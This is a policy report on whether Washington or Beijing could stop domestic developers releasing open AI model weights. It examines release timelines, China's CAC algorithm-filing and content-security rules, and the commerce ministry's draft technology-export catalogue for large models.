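# Can Washington or Beijing Stop Its Own Developers from Releasing AI Model Weights?

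## What has to be stopped, and when, for a government to prevent a weight release?

The weights of an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, are the very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and change the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model, while others put them online for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. In 2026 most of the strongest downloadable models came from Chinese companies, while the leading American companies kept their best models private. Officials in both countries have begun to worry about what strangers can do with a powerful model once it is public, and therefore about whether their governments could stop a domestic company from releasing one.

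Whether a government can stop a release depends first on timing, then on law and informal pressure. Once a developer has posted the weights online, the government can control very little.

### How a release happens

Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The files come to about 1.56 terabytes in 96 pieces, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported, and a one-gigabit connection at full speed would download them in about three and a half hours. Running the model takes from eight high-end Nvidia processors to 64 or more, depending on the published configuration, so most people who download K3 cannot use it on their own machines. They also do not get everything that went into it.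 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found that none of the 16 notable open releases it counted came with the account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires.

Users of a hosted model, by contrast, reach it through an app or a programming interface that sends their requests to machines the developer controls, and the weights never leave those machines. The developer can watch for misuse, filter answers, ban a customer or shut down the service.

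Training comes first and takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. A government can notice an effort of that size, but even the developer does not yet know exactly what the model will be able to do. Internal testing follows, when the developer can still alter the model. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, Bloomberg, November 2026) reports that Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organisations of weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. A government that wants a weaker release rather than no release has to secure the changes at about this stage.

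Some developers then offer the model as a hosted service before they publish the weights, and that gap is an outsider's best chance to act before the release. Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed K3 well below the strongest American models. On 41 tasks that asked for a working attack on a piece of browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3 did complete a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts. Neither agency had any authority over Moonshot, and only the Chinese government could have stopped the release in the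 four days that remained.

Often there is no such gap. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with its weights on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, three weeks later. CAISI had downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and run them on its own servers, as anyone with the right hardware could have done.

The upload itself takes hours at most, and needs no factory, shipper or customs post. From then on other people hold copies.

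### Why taking the files down achieves little

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, expected in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that a government order to remove published weights would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. He thought companies might still delete the files from their main pages to comply formally. AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, likewise concluded that a developer that publishes weights permanently gives up control over access, which monitoring, filters and user bans all require. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often undo.

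Developers also build new models from released weights. About 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face in mid-2026 started from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to the National Law Review, and an order to Alibaba would not reach any of them. Cloud companies in other countries run Chinese models on their own hardware for paying customers. Beijing seems to accept this limit on its control. The export controls it drafted in October 2026 would cover weights above set thresholds but exclude technology already in the public domain, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

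Withdrawing a model after release would slow latecomers and might end the developer's own updates. With a model as big as K3, pressure on the few companies able to host it could also cut casual use a good deal. But most of those companies are outside the reach of the developer's government, and a determined attacker needs only one surviving copy and rented servers. Nobody can now recall DeepSeek's model or GLM-5.3, and both can help attackers. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike who found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In late October Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

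To prevent a weight release, a government has to learn of the plan in time and have a way to make the developer hold the weights. The plan to release K3's weights was public knowledge for eleven days. For GLM-5.2, the government would have needed to learn of the plan beforehand, either from inside the company or through a rule requiring the company to ask.

### Three powers that are easy to confuse

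Public debate tends to confuse stopping a domestic developer from publishing an AI model with two other ways of restricting one.

A government can restrict a hosted model at any time and lift the restriction later, because the weights stay with the developer. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department demanded licences before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The episode shows that Washington can interrupt a service, but not that it can stop a weight release, which is much harder.

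A government may also ban its own citizens and companies from using the other country's models. In July 2026 the White House favoured banning particular Chinese models over a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that by November officials were considering a rule to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. Such measures would apply to American users and hosts after the weights were published, and the weights would stay online for everyone else.

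From here on, this report is about each government's power over its own developers before they publish. A government's strength in one of these powers is poor evidence of its strength in another. Washington could keep Kimi out of every federal office and still have no lawful way to stop an American start-up from posting its weights.

### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Moonshot leads the field in China. It has published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). DeepSeek published its V4 models in April, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and Tencent released Hy4 in November. The June 2026 chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* places MiniMax among the companies close behind the frontier.

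Alibaba has long been one of the most prolific publishers of model weights and still offers smaller Qwen models for download, but it launched its latest flagship without the weights. Ding and Anderson place that decision among the changes that followed Beijing's October proposal. Webster concluded that company strategy explained an earlier closed Alibaba flagship better than government influence did, since rivals kept publishing. Outsiders can't tell from a withheld model whether the government or the company decided to withhold it, which will make Beijing's power to stop releases hard to measure.

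American companies also release the weights of some models, but usually ones smaller than their best. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for download on 5 August 2025 and the hosted-only GPT-5 two days later. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. Google published Gemma 4 in April 2026 but keeps its Gemini models hosted. Meta, known for its downloadable Llama series, still publishes some weights, but Epoch AI lists its April flagship, Muse Spark, as available only through an interface. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models. Among smaller firms, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini in late November, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put it level with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, a model of a size people run on their own computers.

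The strongest American models are available only as hosted services. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. Webster concludes that because the leading American developers do not release their best models openly, nobody has been able to observe whether the US government would step in if one of them tried. Chinese companies do publish their flagship models, or did until recently, so there is some evidence both when officials allow releases and when they interfere.

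### How widely people use them, and how far behind they are

OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of AI models. People's Daily reported that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on the platform in the week of 9 to 15 November, and had led its rankings for 29 weeks. OpenRouter's figures miss most of the traffic that goes straight to OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Chinese total may include models that are not open-weight. According to a Mozilla count that Tom's Hardware reported in September, eight of the platform's ten busiest models in August were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those.

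Download figures support the same conclusion. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to July 2026, according to Xinhua. The Chinese industry ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide is less reliable, because state media gave the same round number in July and November, and one automated system can download a file many times. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Release makes tracking difficult because a company running a downloaded model doesn't have to tell anyone.

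Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend on who measures the gap and which capabilities they test. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. CAISI found larger gaps. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported, and judged GLM-5.2 about equal to an OpenAI model six months older. On cyber skills alone, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI measured six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October.

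The newest estimates disagree most. Tom's Hardware suggested in late November that the lag could reach nine months, as Washington closes off access to rented chips and American companies make their models harder to copy from. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises tracking by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who found that K3.1 Pro on its release day matched a Claude model only 64 days older. He uses one early version of the Artificial Analysis index throughout, which makes dates comparable but may overstate newer models' ability if the old tests have become easy. The current version has added tests on which Chinese models do worse. A lag of four to eight months in general ability seems a fair estimate, though K3.1 Pro may be closer.

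AISI regards the lag as preparation time, the months in which defenders can use the strongest hosted models before something similar becomes downloadable. Beijing has more control over that lag than Washington does. If only Washington restrained its developers, the best open-weight models would be hardly less capable, because Chinese companies make them. If only Beijing did, the best open-weight models would be the weaker ones that American and other firms chose to publish, and China would give up a position that its state media celebrate. Each government therefore has reason to care what the other's developers release, and to want something in return for restraining its own.

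Officials could base such a bargain on a release threshold, meaning a level of computing power, size or capability above which a company may not publish weights, or may do so only with permission. For the bargain to work, each government would have to be able to stop its own developers in the short time before an upload, even if a company did not want to stop. It would also have to convince its rival that it would do so, which is hard because published weights cannot be recalled and the rival would learn of a breach only when everyone else did.

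## Can China's algorithm filing and content-security review block the publication of weights?

Chinese companies must submit their chatbots to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and chief online censor, before the public may use them. The CAC can reject a chatbot at this stage, but its power to do so comes from three sets of rules that apply to services offered to users. The rules took effect between 2022 and 2023, and none of them mentions model weights.

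### From news feeds to chatbots

The earliest rules, in force since March 2022, cover the algorithms that decide what people see in news feeds, search results and video apps, as well as algorithms that generate content. They apply to anyone who uses such algorithms to provide internet information services in mainland China (DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022).

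A provider has extra duties if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could sway a large audience or help people organise. It must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The filing contains the provider's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the provider intends to make public. The provider has ten working days after the service starts to do this, and officials then have thirty working days to issue a filing number or explain what is missing, so the timetable does not delay a launch. A provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a small sum for a large developer.

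The rules on "deep synthesis", China's term for AI-made text, images, voices and video, followed in January 2023 and reach a little further up the supply chain. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, require "technical supporters" of a service to file, as well as the company that runs it. Anyone in either group who supplies tools for generating faces or voices, or other content that might touch national security or the nation's image, must also assess those tools. On a broad reading, a developer whose published model powers somebody else's face-swapping app is a technical supporter. That reading is strained, because a developer that posts weights may never learn who uses them. Even then, officials would not have a veto, because the developer may do the assessment itself or hire a professional body.

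Chatbots and image generators got their own rules in August 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI services. The April draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress 2023). The final text kept that duty only for services with the same power to influence opinion or mobilise people. This fits the "Catch-Up Era" that *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes, lasting from 2022 to early 2025, when Beijing loosened its restrictions to help the economy.

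The scope of the final measures matters most for open weights. In the translation reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the measures cover the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". Officials can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

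For filing, the Interim Measures refer providers to the 2022 procedure, which lets a company file after launch. In practice, providers must finish the assessment and the filing before they go to market, according to chinapolicy, a newsletter on Chinese policy, and their apps must display the model's name and filing number. The CAC therefore controls whether a hosted chatbot can enter the Chinese market.

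### What a provider has to pass

Since November 2025, companies have been able to prepare for review using a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in its number means the standard is recommended, but its drafters, who included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, wrote it to support filing, registration and testing, so a company that wants a filing number has a strong reason to meet it. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

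The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern the "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as copying protected work, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation and damage to health. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply only to sensitive uses such as medical advice or critical infrastructure.

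Most of the work falls on the company:

- It samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and drops the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy".
- It checks the filtered training data again. At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, go to human reviewers, who must find 96% of them acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and there the pass mark is 98%.
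- It keeps a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and updates it every week.
- It writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, with 50 or more for each political or discriminatory one, and refreshes them monthly. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of the listed risks.
- It writes 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must not refuse. The second set has to include questions on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by training the model to avoid politics altogether.

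Outside evaluators and regulators can use the same methods. The 2022 rules also let the CAC, together with the telecommunications, police and market regulators, assess an algorithm directly and set a deadline for fixing any problems.

The 90% test also affects open models. It applies to what the model itself produces, before any filtering, so the company has to train the model to give acceptable answers. If the company later publishes the weights, they carry that political training. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, likewise observes that Chinese models carry some political discipline in their weights at release. The CAC's domestic rules therefore shape the models that foreigners download, at least until they retrain them.

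Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services by the end of October 2026, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Another 955 applications had gone through a lighter registration with local authorities, which is open to products built on a model already on file. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a total of 748 services at the end of 2025, so officials have accepted about 50 a month this year, up from 37 a month last year. These figures count services, and ABC Color warns against reading them as numbers of models or companies.

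Waiting times are harder to establish. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the security assessment, and the thirty working days in the 2022 rules start only once a file is complete. Apple may have waited nearly thirteen months. The CAC listed Apple Intelligence as filed on 8 July 2026, but the filing number printed in IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) contains the digits 20250616, which appear to be a date. Apple is a foreign company using Alibaba's model, so its wait is a poor guide to a Chinese start-up's. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, a pace it could hardly keep if each version had to wait a year. Either the CAC reviews domestic models much faster, or one filing covers several versions of a service.

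### Is an upload a service?

A Chinese company that posts a new model's weights but offers no app or interface needs the CAC's acceptance only if posting the weights counts as providing a generative AI service to the public in China.

The argument that the filing rules cover published weights starts from the definition of a provider. The Interim Measures include those who offer services "through programmable interfaces and other means", and an official who wanted to could count a download as "other means". The CAC has also accepted filings for services that don't run on the company's own servers. etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the CAC announced filings for three assistants that run on the phone itself, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun. Apple's was one of seven such filings in July. Downloading a small open model and running it on a laptop is similar.

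The other duties in the measures, however, suggest that uploading weights is not a service. A provider must sign agreements with registered users, protect their records, keep the service stable, handle complaints, stop illegal output and cut off users who break the law. A company can do all of that for a phone assistant because it stays connected to the phone. The national standard relies on that connection. It requires users to activate an on-device model through official channels, and the company to install a security module that checks answers against a keyword list, keeps logs and receives updates. A developer that has published weights can do none of this for a stranger's copy. If an upload were a service, practically every open-weight release would immediately break the rules. The seven ministries and agencies are unlikely to have intended that, since the same document encourages companies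 to share algorithms and computing resources.

The better reading is that the service begins when someone runs the model for the public, and whoever runs it is the provider. A Chinese cloud company that puts an open model behind a public chatbot has to file or register. A bank that runs the same weights for its own staff does not, because the exclusion covers organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide to Chinese AI regulation for companies by lawyers at Han Kun, also describes the 2022 and 2023 rules as imposing duties on those who provide services in mainland China and, for synthetic content, on their technical supporters.

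Where the company posts the files makes some difference. Hugging Face is an American site with users worldwide, so an upload there is a weak case of providing a service to the public in mainland China. ModelScope, its Chinese counterpart, serves mainland users, and the CAC can easily act against it. Even there, officials have more control over the site than over the developer. In the CAC's recurring enforcement campaigns, hosts of open-source communities can face penalties for failing to verify users' identities or to remove problematic models promptly, according to chinapolicy. This lets Beijing get a model removed from a Chinese site, but only after publication.

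Practice is consistent with the narrow reading but can't prove it. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's full weights on 27 July. The 2022 timetable gives a company ten working days to report a change to its filing, and that period ended on 30 July, counting from the day K3 opened to users. Moonshot could therefore have met the deadline after publishing the weights, and the thirty working days allowed to officials would have run into September. If the CAC required a fresh filing before K3 launched as a hosted service, it saw the model earlier. But it would have been reviewing the service, and accepting the service would not have settled whether Moonshot could publish the weights.

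Webster is sure that Beijing could stop a release "through legal or other means", so he concludes from releases like this one that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. He does not name the legal means, and the releases don't show whether officials lacked the power under the CAC's rules or had it and chose not to use it. Proposals from Chinese legal scholars are a better clue, because several of them call for new controls. Chen Bing of Nankai University told a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May that ordinary open-source technology should go through a filing process, frontier technology should need a security assessment and export controls, and core technology bearing on national security should in principle stay closed. Chen would have little reason to propose a filing process for open-source releases if uploads already needed one. Cheung and Wang, who report the proposal,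 found the same reasoning in a commentary account run by state television, but not in any legislation by August.

The CAC's one indirect means of pressure is over developers that also run a popular chatbot in China, since officials can suspend the service or delay its next filing. They would be using those powers to block the publication of weights, which the rules do not provide for, and the threat would be weak against a laboratory that earns its money abroad or has no Chinese product.

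### New rules for open models

In 2025 and 2026, Chinese officials and standards bodies produced several documents that come closer to addressing open models, but none requires a permit to publish weights. The October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, the article supports the technology while stressing ethics and the monitoring and assessment of risk. It is general and leaves the procedure to later rules. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is guidance without penalties, so a company could ignore its advice on open models without breaking the law.

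The standards bodies have gone into more detail. One national standard, in force since March 2025, covers the structure and compatibility of open-source licences. Another, still a draft, sets technical requirements for platforms that host open models, and chinapolicy reports that Alibaba Cloud and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped write it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that, by September 2026, work had begun on rules for how companies release and reuse open models. These rules are the most relevant to publishing weights, but a standard only guides companies and cannot stop a release unless a law or a regulator makes it compulsory.

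Much of the other draft guidance concerns users. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a draft guide to installing, configuring and removing OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model act on a user's computer (MLex, *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*, 2026). In July it proposed a method for grading the security of AI applications, which is open for public comment until September 2027, according to China Briefing.

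In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments published draft rules on ethics review for AI that would apply to developers before they offer any service. The rules list research activities that need a second opinion from outside experts. According to Mondaq, the list covers systems that merge humans with machines, systems that steer public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems, and officials can add to it. If they added the training of models with dangerous cyber or biological skills, they would learn of such projects during development. But the review covers the research, not the decision to publish, so blocking the release of weights would need a further rule. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports the planning ministry's July 2026 announcement that it would speed up work on a general AI law. That law could require a permit for releasing weights, if the leadership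 wants one.

### Dangerous skills are not on the test

Even if the CAC did treat an upload as a service, its review would be poor at catching the models that worry foreign governments. The 31 risks nearly all concern the content of a model's answers. A careful company would include some questions about making pathogens, which could fall under terrorism, national security or harm to health. But the company chooses its own questions, and a model can pass with up to a tenth of its answers failing. That tolerance may be sensible for insults and political slips, which a hosted service can filter out, but it is far too loose for instructions that could kill people, especially in a model that anyone can download.

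The required tests also do not measure what a model can do when it works on a long task with tools, so they would miss attacks like the ones on Firefox that Epoch AI got from GLM-5.3. A model could refuse to discuss separatism, explain the lives of revolutionary martyrs correctly and pass every test, yet still be very good at breaking into computer networks. Enforcement campaigns have similar priorities. Those of 2025 targeted unfiled models, tutorials for banned products, rumours and pornography. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and six million items of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. Weak enforcement is a separate problem, and even perfect enforcement would not close the gap in the tests.

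Huang Li, another of the scholars whom Cheung and Wang discuss, would close this gap with a negative list. It would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that could help someone synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or whose parameters could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. To apply such a list, officials would need capability tests and power over publication wherever it happens, and the CAC's three sets of rules give them neither. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered their open releases in October with the commerce ministry, as technology exports, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

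## What do China's technology export rules demand before weights go abroad?

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under the commerce ministry's technology export rules, which are separate from the CAC's rules. The CAC reviews services for people inside China, while the ministry controls technology that leaves the country, so a developer without a chatbot can still come under the ministry's rules. Those rules did not name large AI models until October 2026. Developers must now register some releases in advance, and a pending draft would require them to get a licence.

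### The law and the list

Chinese law allows technology to leave the country freely by default. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, whose latest revision took effect on 1 March 2026, lets the commerce ministry make exceptions. Together with other departments, the ministry publishes a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted technologies, which need an export licence. The Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, which set out the procedure, define an export as a transfer of technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, as a ministry official explained in 中評社's *《中國禁止出口限制出口技術目錄》修訂發布* (2023). For technologies not in the catalogue, the exporter only has to register the contract within 60 days after it takes effect, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes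 Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

An exporter must apply twice for a licence. Before serious negotiations with a foreign buyer, it applies to the local commerce bureau, which has 30 working days to decide together with the local science authorities. After signing a contract, it applies again, and the ministry has 15 working days to decide whether to grant the licence. The contract has no effect until the licence arrives. The two reviews alone can take nine weeks. The procedure assumes a foreign buyer and a contract, which a developer that posts weights on a website doesn't have.

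China drew up its catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export after joining the World Trade Organization in December 2001, to keep some exceptions to its new openness, according to CISTEC's *中国における「輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト」の施行について* (2023). CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on trade controls, says the list at first covered ordinary technologies with no security significance. The ministries' 2020 list of changes still dealt with silkworm breeding, caffeine and map-making. China controls gallium, germanium and graphite under a separate Export Control Law.

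### How the catalogue reached TikTok

The same 2020 revision added algorithms to the restricted list. Beijing made the change after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets to an American company, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Arguably the most valuable thing on sale was the recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses each user's next video, which TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance controlled. The revision didn't name TikTok, but it required ByteDance to get a licence before selling the algorithm abroad, so Beijing could block any sale that included it.

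Officials had shown that they could adapt a trade list to a single transaction. The TikTok case is a weaker precedent for weights, because the veto relied on the buyer's willingness to wait. An American company paying billions would want clean legal title, so it had its own reasons to wait for a Chinese licence. Someone who downloads weights from Hugging Face doesn't need a valid contract with the developer, and the developer isn't waiting for payment.

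### Forty new entries

Officials began work on the latest revision in the first half of 2026, according to a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported by The Business Times. They were therefore already preparing the new list when the commerce ministry held the meetings with AI companies that the press reported in July. The ministry confirms that it listened to the main companies before publishing its proposal, in a Q&A reprinted by IT之家 (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights during this period. The catalogue did not yet cover weights, so officials would have needed some other power to stop the release.

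On 16 October the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide from the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six AI entries that would be prohibited and 17 that would be restricted. The commerce ministry asked the public to send comments to its security and control bureau. In December 2022, for the previous general revision, it had directed them to its department for trade in services. The change suggests that the ministry now treats the list mainly as a security tool.

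The prohibited AI entries, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists them, cover:

- AI that writes malicious code, alters it to escape detection and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.
- Large models offered as services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category of data.
- High-performance agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for use in the same kinds of sensitive system.
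- Highly accurate tools for checking whether content is AI-made, where they deal with risks from Chinese network data crossing the border.

The restricted list is longer and more varied. It includes AI that finds software vulnerabilities, several agent techniques, chip designs, software for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors, voice identification and translation of China's minority languages. It also includes models trained on "important data", a category below core data. That entry doesn't apply if the data is lawfully available to the public, or if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets further conditions on safety and on what the model can reproduce. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the entry could apply to a company that sends weights abroad even if all the training data stays in China.

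The entry that matters most for open releases covers the core technology of large models. It names the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for improving training and for speeding up the finished model. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, or individual weights.
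- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The Straits Times described the tests as partly cumulative, so that a very large model would be restricted only if its developer had also used important data. The two law firms and ChinaTalk's analysis of the draft, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), treat the three tests as alternatives, which is the safer reading.

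### Which models the tests would catch

Using Epoch AI's estimates, ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the computing test's threshold of 10^26 operations by 20 October. The largest stood at roughly 2×10^25, a fifth of the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold, and California's law on frontier models also uses it.

The size test already applies to some models. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai had none, but both have models near or above one trillion and could pass the threshold with their next releases. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion. Size is a suitable measure for Chinese models because many developers, short of chips, build very large models that use only a small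 part of their parameters on each request. Counting training operations makes these models look weaker than they are. But developers choose the size of their models, so a company could stop just short of two trillion.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. The draft names no ranking body and accepts public evaluations of overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency "or others". Rankings often differ, and a cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone. The phrase "at the time of export" also creates a problem for officials that ChinaTalk's analysts do not raise. When a company publishes a new model and its weights on the same day, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, the model has no public ranking at the time of export. By the time it is ranked, the weights are public, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. The test would therefore work mainly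 on models that users can try as a hosted service before the weights are released, as they could with K3.

Tools raise a similar problem. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes AI models run faster and more cheaply. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, makes a case that DeepInfer needs a licence, because the draft restricts methods of speeding up a model and DeepInfer supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter. But he concludes that nobody outside the two ministries can tell whether it does.

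### What is in force and what is only proposed

The lists are not yet law. The public could comment until 15 November, and a note Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December still called the announcement a consultation draft. No final catalogue had appeared by then. For the previous broad revision, the ministry took comments until 28 January 2023 and did not publish the final catalogue until 21 December. That draft would have added seven entries, for a total of 139, but the final catalogue added four and had 134. A narrower revision in July 2025, translated by CSET (2025), added battery-making technology.

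Since the day Announcement No. 48 appeared, anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list has had to register first on the commerce ministry's online platform. This duty lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. It covers transferring ownership abroad, licensing technology in China for use abroad, passing control of it to a foreign owner, and any other case the ministry later specifies. It also covers exports that were under way on 16 October. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim duty.

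An open release probably counts as licensing for use abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example of that category, and an open model's licence normally lets anyone in the world use it. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk's analysts think it may be aimed at open-sourcing and at code shared between companies in the same group. Akin is more cautious and considers it unsettled which activities companies must register.

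Registering is not the same as getting permission. The ministry says it wants to use registration to learn what companies plan to export, manage exports better and guard against risks. In its explanation, it mentions no waiting period, test of the model or ground for refusing a registration.

The only public evidence of how this works is the Yuyuan Tantian post of 22 October, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered since the announcement and had then completed their open-sourcing and the licensing of their technology for use overseas. The Business Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, used "approval" in its headline, but the Chinese wording given by IT之家 refers only to completing registration. If the account is accurate, the whole process took six days at most. The post did not name the products. Neither company was on ChinaTalk's list of developers with models above two trillion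 parameters, so they may have registered because of a ranking or a tool such as DeepInfer, or to be safe. The post was also meant to reassure. It appeared when foreign customers were worried about losing access to Chinese models, and it said companies could carry on business as usual.

Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a better test. It is the largest open model in the world, so it must be at least as big as K3, and it is missing from ChinaTalk's 20 October count. If Moonshot released it after registration began, the company should have registered first. State media named only DeepSeek and MiniMax.

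### New releases and old ones

The draft treats the same restricted model differently depending on how it leaves China, as the ministry explained in its answers:

| How a restricted model goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an interface, app or website | Outside the controls |
| A light version runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls, though the ministry has not defined "light" |
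| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| A foreign customer receives the weights and runs them | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

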